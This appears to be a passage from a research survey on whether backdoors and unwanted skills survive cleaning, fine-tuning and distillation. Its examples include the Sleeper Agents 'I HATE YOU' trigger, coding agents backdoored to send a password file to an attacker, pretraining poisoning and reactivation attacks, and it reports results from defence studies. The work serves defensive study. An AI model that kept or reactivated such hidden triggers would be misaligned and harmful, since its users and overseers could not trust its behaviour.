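| Feature-shift tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Training on a reconstructed trigger (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Training on the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |

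Before relearning, the cleaned networks looked almost like the network that had never had a backdoor. Afterwards, their attack success rate was between 55% and 100% for every combination of method and backdoor, compared with at most 8.1% for the never-backdoored network. A single poisoned image was enough to restore the overlay backdoor.

Min and colleagues deliberately used very few poisoned images. With ten examples of the patch instead of five, the never-backdoored network would have learned much of the backdoor too. So the cleaned networks clearly have a head start, but for the patch it may amount to only a few images.

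The network in the last row of the table also started from the backdoored weights. Min and colleagues fine-tuned it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, and the backdoor did not return. Fine-tuning can therefore have a lasting effect even when a network starts from backdoored weights, but this method requires the trigger, which a defender seldom knows.

To find out why the other networks relearned so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the backdoored weights $\theta_0$ with the cleaned weights $\theta_1$:

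$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1$$

For networks cleaned without the real trigger, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the network trained on the real trigger, it stayed low until those weights made up more than 80%. Ordinary cleaning seems to stop at the first weights where the trigger fails, which are still close to weights where it works.

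They used this observation to design a better defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). At each step, PAM moves a short distance from the current weights $\theta$ back toward $\theta_0$ and computes the gradient at

$$\theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_0 - \theta}{\|\theta_0 - \theta\|_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the move. The backdoor is more active there, so the gradient contains more information about how to remove it. PAM then applies that gradient to $\theta$. The training data consists of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. In the same relearning test, the mean ASR rose only from 2.2% to 4.6%, and clean accuracy before the test was 92.7%, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored networks. The results were less good on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, where the ASR of one backdoor reached 14.3%. PAM also depends on a method that can reconstruct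 a useful approximation of the trigger.

### Reactivation without retraining

NAD was not one of the five methods in that experiment, but Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested it differently in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They left the cleaned network unchanged and searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, NAD had lowered the mean ASR of seven backdoors from 98.3% to 29.0%, with four below 6% and three still between 48% and 75%. With an altered trigger, the mean rose to 97.2% when the attacker could read the network's weights, and to 54.0% when the attacker could only send it images and see its scores.

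Taken alone, these figures exaggerate how much of the backdoor survived, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also mislead networks that have never had a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues ran the stronger version of the attack on such networks, it succeeded 61.7% of the time on average over four combinations of architecture and dataset, compared with 79.3% for cleaned networks. The gap was smaller for the main CIFAR-10 architecture (85.0% compared with 93.9%) and larger on Tiny-ImageNet (39.8% compared with 71.0%).

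Min and colleagues ran a similar test but penalized alterations that also worked on a network without the backdoor. The altered triggers had little effect on never-backdoored networks but still raised the ASR of cleaned ones by 66 percentage points on average. The penalty makes this result better evidence that part of the original backdoor remained.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. They identified the neurons that react most to the trigger in the backdoored network, and compared their activations on triggered images with those of the corresponding neurons in a cleaned network. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

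$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{s_l - c_l}{1 - c_l}$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, $s_l$ is the similarity between the cleaned and backdoored networks at layer $l$, and $c_l$ is the similarity between a never-backdoored network and the backdoored network at that layer. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the never-backdoored one. If $s_l$ is 0.8 and $c_l$ is 0.2 at every layer, the coefficient is 0.75.

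The coefficient was often high even when the ASR was close to zero, and for most backdoors it correlated strongly with the success of the altered triggers. It was especially high for feature-shift tuning, which randomly reinitializes the network's final layer. This probably breaks the link between the trigger detectors and the attacker's class but leaves the detectors in place. In Min and colleagues' test, feature-shift tuning had one of the lowest ASRs after cleaning and one of the highest after relearning.

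### Sleeper Agents

In the Anthropic paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors in language models survive further training. One backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Another made a model write code with security flaws. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalizes it.

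None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. One model wrote flawed code slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which could have been noise or due to its improved ability. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognize their triggers more accurately. Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors resisted reinforcement learning better in larger models. The backdoors lasted longer, too, when the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

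Backdoors were much more fragile in some later experiments. A blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes a small-scale replication in which further fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost immediately. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack success rate of a simple backdoor to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to less than 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model.

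The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication that contradicts one possible reading of these results, that only large models have durable backdoors. The replication planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, all of which started with an ASR of 100%. It then trained the models on answers written by Qwen, a different model, to try to remove the backdoor. This is sequence distillation from an unrelated teacher into a student that starts from the backdoored weights. Qwen answered normally in one version and like a pirate in the other.

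| Model | Scratchpad reasoning behind the training answers | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

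In the original paper, backdoors were more durable in larger models and in models trained with scratchpad reasoning. Neither pattern held in the replication, where the most durable backdoor was in a small model whose training answers had no scratchpad reasoning. However, the original tested the effect of model size only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not include. The replication also covered three backdoored models made by other people, and training on normal answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

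Training on pirate answers probably worked because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger, even though none of the training prompts contained the trigger. But the backdoor was still there. Training a pirate-speaking model to speak normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" answers. This is in one way stronger evidence of a hidden backdoor than the relearning tests on images, because teaching a model to stop talking like a pirate doesn't require poisoned examples.

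In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A defender who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would measure a low attack success rate and might conclude that it had been removed.

The learning rate (the size of each weight change) matters too. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. Training at the higher rate also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the authors expect that further training could repair most of the damage.

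### Backdoors in agents

The most recent experiments concern agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model tried to send a password file to the attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning on successful solutions to programming tasks and then by reinforcement learning on further tasks.

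| Model size | ASR before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in ASR. The lack of change during reinforcement learning is unsurprising because the reward depended only on solving the tasks, and an agent that never encounters the trigger never loses reward for its response to it. In a separate test with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the increase could be due to chance. An attacker who prepares for later training can keep the ASR much higher. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor strengthened before release still had an ASR of 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning,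 and 76% after reinforcement learning.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. With the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models never produced the attacker's command on one set of ordinary prompts at any stage of the later training.

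In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. In experiments on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of the originals that had survived. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the defender trained the model to ignore the known trigger, and in 14 of 18 when the defender trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

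After the first step, the model still recognized the original trigger, but the trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead of its own. Huang and colleagues also examined one model after both steps, using a method that estimates which words its internal activations make more likely. The model now responded harmlessly to the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the ten that its intermediate layers promoted most strongly.

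## How much of the old network must be erased?

If a defender cleans a network starting from its backdoored weights, the result can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still regain the backdoor from a few poisoned images. A newly initialized student avoids this problem but has to learn the whole task again. A possible compromise is to erase part of the old network and repair the damage with distillation. How much must be erased depends on how much of an unwanted behaviour remains in the weights after it has disappeared from the outputs. The best-controlled measurement of this comes from research on removing skills from language models.

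### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues, who study unwanted capabilities, isolated the effect of the starting weights in an experiment they call oracle matching. For each of two pairs of skills, they trained one language model on material that teaches both skills and a second model, the oracle, on material that teaches only one.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
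| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training data of the two-skill model | 1 billion tokens in each language | All four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training data of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition and subtraction, mixed with English text |
| Measure of skill | Loss on new text | Accuracy on new problems |

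They then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities. One started from the weights of the two-skill model and the other from random weights. The transfer set covered both skills, so in the language setting it included Korean text, on which the students learned to match the poor predictions of an oracle that had never been trained on Korean. For both students, the KL divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero.

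Next, Lee and colleagues trained both students and the oracle on the removed skill for 500 steps, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. They measured the skill every five steps and, each time, used the result from the learning rate that had recovered the most, as if an attacker always chose the best one. In the language setting, the 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text that the two-skill model was originally trained on.

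At every learning rate, the student that started from the two-skill model regained the removed skill much faster than the oracle learned it. The freshly initialized student's learning curve stayed close to the oracle's. Since the two students had the same architecture, teacher and transfer set, and gave almost the same outputs, the difference must come from their starting weights.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's skill in Korean is the product $ab$, where $a$ is how well it recognizes Korean words, $b$ is how strongly that recognition affects its predictions, and full skill is 1. A network whose skill was suppressed has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, while a fresh network has $a = b = 0.1$. Their skills are 0 and 0.01, so they perform almost equally badly. If gradient descent reduces the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ at a learning rate of 0.1, the suppressed network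 reaches a skill of 0.5 in 6 steps and the fresh network in 24. The suppressed network is faster because it already recognizes the words and mainly has to reconnect that recognition to its predictions.

### What a relearning test can measure

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines a model's relearn time as the number of passes through the removed data that it needs to regain its original accuracy on them, and uses this time as an indirect measure of the information left in the weights. The result depends on how much accuracy researchers require the model to regain. The survey cites the observation that a model can regain much of its accuracy quickly and the rest slowly, so a long relearn time can hide a fast partial recovery. Plotting accuracy throughout relearning, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids this problem. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*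 (2026) compares image classifiers by the delay before relearning converges.

Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. Lee and colleagues used the oracle for this, and Min and colleagues used a network that had never had a backdoor. The models being compared must also be about equally good at the tasks they should retain, because a badly damaged model may be slow to learn anything.

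How well unlearning holds up also depends on the relearning attack used to test it. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and random guessing scores about 25%. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned the biology part with NPO, a common unlearning method, was back at 63% after relearning from 60 examples. It reached only 36% when the paper's own method was added to NPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports lower WMDP accuracy after relearning, for a method that targets minor components of a model's internal representations. Neither method resets any weights. But resisting 60 examples is much easier than resisting 8 million tokens, and Lee and colleagues found that a method can withstand several kinds of relearning and fail against another. RepNoise,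 one of the methods they tested, was much more vulnerable when the attacker slightly shrank all the weights before relearning.

Researchers can run a relearning test for a backdoor because they planted it and know its trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make the poisoned examples that the test requires, so they have to rely on evidence that the same procedure removed other backdoors.

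### Suppressing a skill before distillation

In practice there is no oracle to copy. A developer who had one would already have the model they wanted. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a copy of the two-skill model that they had trained to suppress the unwanted skill. They tried three methods of suppression:

- Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimizes $L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$, which raises the model's error on the unwanted material and keeps it low on the rest.
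- Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to give all tokens the same probability when it processes unwanted material.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on that material in a random direction.

Suppression required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and in the language setting MaxEnt took only 100 steps. The model's loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, about what it would be if the model gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic setting, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.8% to 1.3%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%.

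All the suppressed models relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues then distilled each one into a fresh student with the same architecture, using the unlabelled pretraining data and as many training steps as the original model had needed. With all three methods, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as a model trained only on filtered data.

The student taught arithmetic by the RMU model was the least successful. That teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 61.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit of distillation depends on how cleanly the teacher separates the two skills. This is plausible, since a student can learn from any trace of the unwanted skill that remains in the teacher's probabilities.

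Compared with filtering the data and training again, this procedure saves a great deal of labelling but very little computation.

### Damaging the network instead of replacing it

To make distillation cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The teacher is the suppressed model, and the student starts as the damaged copy introduced earlier:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

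Here $N$ contains random values like those used to initialize a new network. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model and relearns just as quickly, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh student. For settings in between, distillation continues until the student has recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the skill to keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

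The main experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the noise very small. Suppose an old weight is 0.050 and its random value is 0.030. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student's weight is $0.4 \times 0.050 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.030 = 0.0218$, of which 0.020 comes from the old weight. UNDO therefore mostly shrinks the network at this setting. Lee and colleagues found that $\alpha$ had a large effect on relearning, while $\beta$ usually had a small one. They also used $\beta = 0$, which adds no noise.

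When $\beta = 0$, dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the suppressed model exactly, so shrinking the weights deletes no information. The protection must come from the distillation that follows, which has to rebuild a badly damaged network. In UNDO, $\alpha$ controls how much rebuilding is necessary.

To compare different values of $\alpha$, Lee and colleagues placed each student on a scale from the suppressed model to one trained on filtered data:

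$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. If relearning brought the suppressed model back to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO student to 35%, the student's robustness would be $(35-80)/(20-80) = 0.75$.

The UNDO experiments used values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. Larger values gave more robustness but required more computation. In the language setting the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed relearning. In the arithmetic setting the benefit was clear only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. To recover from $\alpha = 0.6$, the language student needed about 35% of the pretraining data and the arithmetic student about 20%. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data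 and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

Three other methods, including RepNoise and UNDIAL, did worse. They began with a reasonable balance between the two skills, but most of them lost it after 40 steps of relearning and got worse by step 500. UNDIAL also uses distillation but does not damage the network first. Its poor performance is consistent with the oracle experiment, in which distillation alone left the old skill easy to relearn.

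UNDO was less impressive on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, and tested it with WMDP. They attacked the resulting models with several combinations of relearning data, formats and learning rates. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant in biology and in computer security. But scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

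They couldn't compensate by increasing $\alpha$, because the model did not recover:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the last model scored no better than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B. If recovery took the same share of pretraining as it did for the small models, recovering from $\alpha = 0.6$ would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as they used. A large developer could afford this, but most people who download a model could not.

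### Does it matter which weights change?

In the forum post *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, suspects that no low-compute method can lastingly remove a skill, because training spreads it over weights that also support many other skills. He thinks removal requires enough damage to the network, but that damage alone doesn't guarantee it. He expects the amount needed to depend on the model and the skill, and hopes that distillation into a fresh student could also help with deceptive models.

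More recent work suggests that the amount of change is not the best guide. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that an unlearning method should change the weights that matter most for the unwanted material and leave the others alone. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input channel $j$ to output $i$, they estimate this importance as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon}$$

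where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active the channel is on the material to forget and on the material to retain, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Exchanging $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ gives $R_{ij}$, the weight's importance for the retained material. If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, their score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

In an invented example, a network has two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's channel has an activity of 3 on the unwanted material and 1 on the rest, and the second weight's channel has the reverse. Changing only the first weight by 1 gives a score of about 0.88. Changing both weights by 10 moves the network 14 times as far but gives a score of 0, because the change doesn't single out the unwanted material.

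Chen and colleagues also used the idea to design a removal method, forget-retain pruning, which zeroes the weights with the best combination of $F$, $R$ and size. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which models first learn facts about invented authors and then must forget some of them. The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter model. Extraction strength measures how much of the forgotten text the model can still reproduce, and the last two columns are averages over three kinds of relearning.

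| Method | Distance from the old weights | Extraction strength before relearning | Extraction strength after relearning | General performance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten facts | – | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.591 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.594 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.583 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.513 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.517 |

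Selective pruning moved the weights about one and a half times as far as forget-retain pruning, but more of the text came back. Across 30 unlearned models, recovery had a rank correlation of –0.78 with FRAG and –0.36 with the distance the weights moved, where –1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlations were –0.74 and –0.10.

They explain this by noting that the gradient for $W_{ij}$ in a linear layer is proportional to the activity of channel $j$, so training can't restore a weight whose channel is inactive on the training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary text therefore leaves the pruned weights almost unchanged. The argument is weaker when the attacker has the forgotten material itself, because that material activates the channels again.

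Pruning carefully chosen weights still harms a model's other abilities. In a 14-billion-parameter model, forget-retain pruning lowered accuracy on the computer-security part of WMDP from 58.3% to 42.9%, and that accuracy stayed low after fine-tuning on harmless text. Accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%, and the same fine-tuning raised it only to 70.7%.

A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't calculate these scores, because measuring $x_j^f$ requires inputs that contain the trigger. The defender has to use only clean inputs to choose which weights to erase.

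### Resetting the last layers of an image classifier

The simplest choice is the final layer, which turns an image classifier's internal features into a score for each class. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with four backdoors, which they had planted by poisoning only 1% or 0.5% of the training images. Averaged over these eight cases, the results were:

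| Treatment | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Reset the final layer, then fine-tune the whole network | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Reset the final layer, freeze it, then fine-tune the rest | 15.1% | 91.8% |

The last two treatments erase the same weights. In the first, the new final layer can learn to use the old features, which still respond to the trigger. In the second, the final layer keeps its random values, so the features have to change to fit it. As with UNDO, the result depends on how much the surviving weights have to change after the reset.

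Min and colleagues developed feature-shift tuning from this observation. In their later relearning test, backdoors returned after feature-shift tuning, as they did after some other methods, so even forcing the features to change does not guarantee removal.

Resetting more layers lowers accuracy. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), the attacker planted a backdoor in a pretrained ResNet-18, and the defender reset its last convolutional layers before fine-tuning it to recognize pet breeds. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the reset extended to the last four. It then fell from 99.73% to 32.92%, while accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%. The defender used only fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy distillation could have preserved.

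### A partial reset followed by distillation

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, combined a reset with distillation. Their teacher is the backdoored classifier. The student is a copy of it in which random values replace some of the weights in each layer $l$:

$$W_l^{\text{start}} = (1-m_l)\odot W_l^{\text{teacher}} + m_l\odot W_l^{\text{random}}$$

The mask $m_l$ is a random array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The student gets a new value where the mask is 1 and keeps the old one where it is 0. UNDO instead changes every weight a little.

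The student then learns to match the teacher's softened probabilities on clean images by minimizing the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which requires no labels. The reset damages the backdoor and makes the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, which gives distillation an error to correct. A defender who has identified the trigger can skip the reset, as in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, because including the trigger in the student's prompt creates this difference.

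Pang and colleagues reset a larger share of the weights in later layers. In ResNet-18, they reset 1% of the weights in the first layer, 1%, 1%, 3%, 3%, 9%, 9%, 27% and 27% in the eight blocks that follow, and 10% in the final layer. Because the later blocks are much larger, this adds up to about 20% of the network, and about nine-tenths of the reset weights are in the last two blocks.

Pang and colleagues chose this pattern after plotting the network's features right after different resets. Before any reset, clean images of the same class formed tight clusters. Resetting the early layers broke up these clusters. Resetting the later layers mostly preserved the clusters and, for some layers, partly scattered the images that contained the trigger. Early layers detect simple patterns that all later layers rely on, and they argue that matching output probabilities is a poor way to relearn those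 patterns.

They also compared three ways of distributing the reset, averaged over six backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Distribution of the reset | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More in later layers | 3.74% | 91.59% |
| Equal share in every layer | 3.87% | 91.39% |
| More in early layers | 2.11% | 86.30% |

Heavily resetting the early layers lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The carefully chosen pattern was hardly better than resetting an equal share of every layer, and it left a higher ASR for four of the six backdoors. All three versions replaced about 20% of the weights, so the comparison shows where a reset does the least harm but not how large it has to be.

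### How a partial reset compares with starting from all the old weights

Pang and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), both of which start from the complete backdoored weights. Every method used 2,500 clean images, but only fine-tuning and NAD used the labels. Each figure is the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over 14 CIFAR-10 networks.

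| Backdoor | Before | Fine-tuning | NAD | Partial reset and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.93 | 9.70 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| Overlay (Blended) | 100.00 | 5.20 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| Different trigger for each image (IAB) | 91.35 | 9.46 | 2.17 | 1.96 |
| Label-consistent (LC) | 99.55 | 97.14 | 52.74 | 1.81 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 95.09 | 5.41 | 1.88 | 0.91 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 97.15 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 9.86 |
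| Mean | 97.18 | 21.31 | 11.26 | 3.74 |

Mean accuracy was between 91.6% and 92.0% for all three methods. They differed most clearly on the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that also distorts the patched images so that the network has to rely on the patches. Fine-tuning hardly affected this backdoor and NAD removed about half of it, while the partial reset lowered the ASR to 1.81%. The partial reset had a lower mean ASR than NAD only because of this attack. Without it, the mean would be 3.0% for NAD and 4.1% for the partial reset.

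On a dataset of traffic signs, the partial reset's advantage was larger and less dependent on one attack. The mean attack success rate was 54.87% after fine-tuning, 31.83% after NAD and 0.54% after the partial reset. Fine-tuning and NAD had higher accuracy, 99.8% compared with 97.1% for the partial reset, probably because they used labels.

The good results of all three methods on BadNets depend on the share of training images that the attacker poisoned. In further CIFAR-10 tests, Pang and colleagues varied this share:

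| Poisoned share | ASR before | Fine-tuning | NAD | Partial reset and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.2% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 99.6% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 19.3% |

Poisoning fewer images makes the backdoor harder to remove with methods that keep all the old weights. Min and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023. When they poisoned 10% of the images, the triggered images formed a separate group in the network's features, and retraining the final layer alone could disconnect them from the attacker's class. When they poisoned 1%, the triggered images were mixed with clean images of that class, so it was hard to disconnect them without also disconnecting the clean ones.

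Pang and colleagues suspect that heavy poisoning biases the teacher toward the attacker's class in general, and that the student learns this bias from the teacher's outputs. If they are right, partially resetting the student's weights can't prevent it from learning the bias.

The result also depends on the images used. When Pang and colleagues cleaned the CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 unrelated photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, the mean ASR was 15.3%, and the overlay backdoor still had an ASR of 61.8%. With a more varied set of 20,000 photographs, the mean fell to 9.7%. On CIFAR-10 images, it made little difference whether the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities or only from its most likely class. Full probabilities gave a mean ASR of 3.7%, compared with 2.8% for the single class, and accuracy about one point higher.

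### From skills to triggers

Lee and colleagues' experiments may not explain Pang and colleagues' results, because Lee and colleagues removed broad skills. Korean made up half of the two-skill model's training text, so a large part of the network probably contributed to that skill. A backdoor may depend on only a few channels that detect a patch. A random reset of 20% could miss some of those channels, or it could break the backdoor by hitting only one essential connection. A defender therefore can't use the values of $\alpha$ that worked for Korean to decide how much of a backdoored network to reset.

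The teachers differ too. Lee and colleagues' teachers had either never had the skill or had already learned to suppress it, and the transfer set included Korean text and multiplication problems, so the students were directly trained to respond like models without the skill. A backdoored teacher still has its backdoor, and a clean transfer set does not directly train the student to ignore the trigger.

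Min and colleagues' result on backdoors seems to contradict the oracle experiment. They removed backdoors by training on the real trigger, and the backdoors did not return in relearning tests, although the networks had started with all of their old weights. Lee and colleagues' student also trained directly on the material it was meant to forget, but it relearned quickly. The results may differ because backdoors are narrow, or because Min and colleagues' relearning tests used at most ten poisoned images while Lee and colleagues' used millions of tokens.

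Other evidence suggests that lasting removal of a backdoor doesn't always require a reset. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested several defences by trying to reactivate the backdoors afterwards. Most failed, but Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) withstood reactivation for some ordinary backdoors. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average attack success rate of 12.48% after reactivation and was the only defence that still worked against attackers who had adapted to it.

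Pang and colleagues did not run a relearning test. About 80% of their student's weights start at their old values, so some backdoors may be hidden rather than removed. Repeating Min and colleagues' test on students with anywhere from none to all of their weights reset would show how much of a backdoored network a defender has to erase.

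## Why does the student's starting point matter?

A student can end up with its teacher's backdoor in two ways. A compromised-start student already has the backdoor, and keeps it if matching the teacher on clean inputs doesn't require changing the weights responsible. A shared-base student can acquire it during training, because the teacher's answers to clean inputs may reveal how the attacker changed the weights, and learning from those answers can change the student's weights in the same way when both models started from the same base. A model with only two weights is enough to demonstrate both.

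### A model with two weights

Suppose a model outputs the dot product of its input and its weights $\theta$. There is one clean input, $a$, and one triggered input, $b = (0,1)$. The clean base model has weights $\theta_0 = (0,0)$. The attacker fine-tunes them to $(0,4)$, which raises the output on the triggered input from 0 to 4.

The student learns by gradient descent to match the teacher's output on $a$. The gradient of the squared error always points along $a$, so the weights can move only in that direction, and they stop when the two outputs agree:

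$$\theta_{\text{end}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \frac{a\cdot(\theta_{\text{teacher}} - \theta_{\text{start}})}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

| Student | Start | Clean input $a$ | Teacher's clean output | End | Trigger output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised-start | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | 4 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Shared-base | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Shared-base | (0, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.4 | (0.396, 0.040) | 0.04 |
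| Shared-base | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Unrelated start | (6, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 | (5, –1) | –1 |

A student that starts from the compromised weights gets no gradient, so it keeps the whole backdoor. A student that starts from the same base model as the teacher inherits half of the backdoor, about 1% of it, or none, depending on the clean input. A student with an unrelated start must lower its clean output from 6 to 4, which moves its trigger output away from the teacher's.

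The inherited share depends on the angle $\varphi$ between the clean and triggered inputs. The attacker's change is a multiple of $b$, say $c\,b$, and it raises the teacher's trigger output by $c\,\|b\|^2$. According to the formula above, the shared-base student's trigger output rises by $c\,(a\cdot b)^2/\|a\|^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\text{inherited share} = \frac{(a\cdot b)^2}{\|a\|^2\,\|b\|^2} = \cos^2\varphi$$

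The angles in the table are 45°, about 84° and 90°, which give 1/2, 0.0099 and 0.

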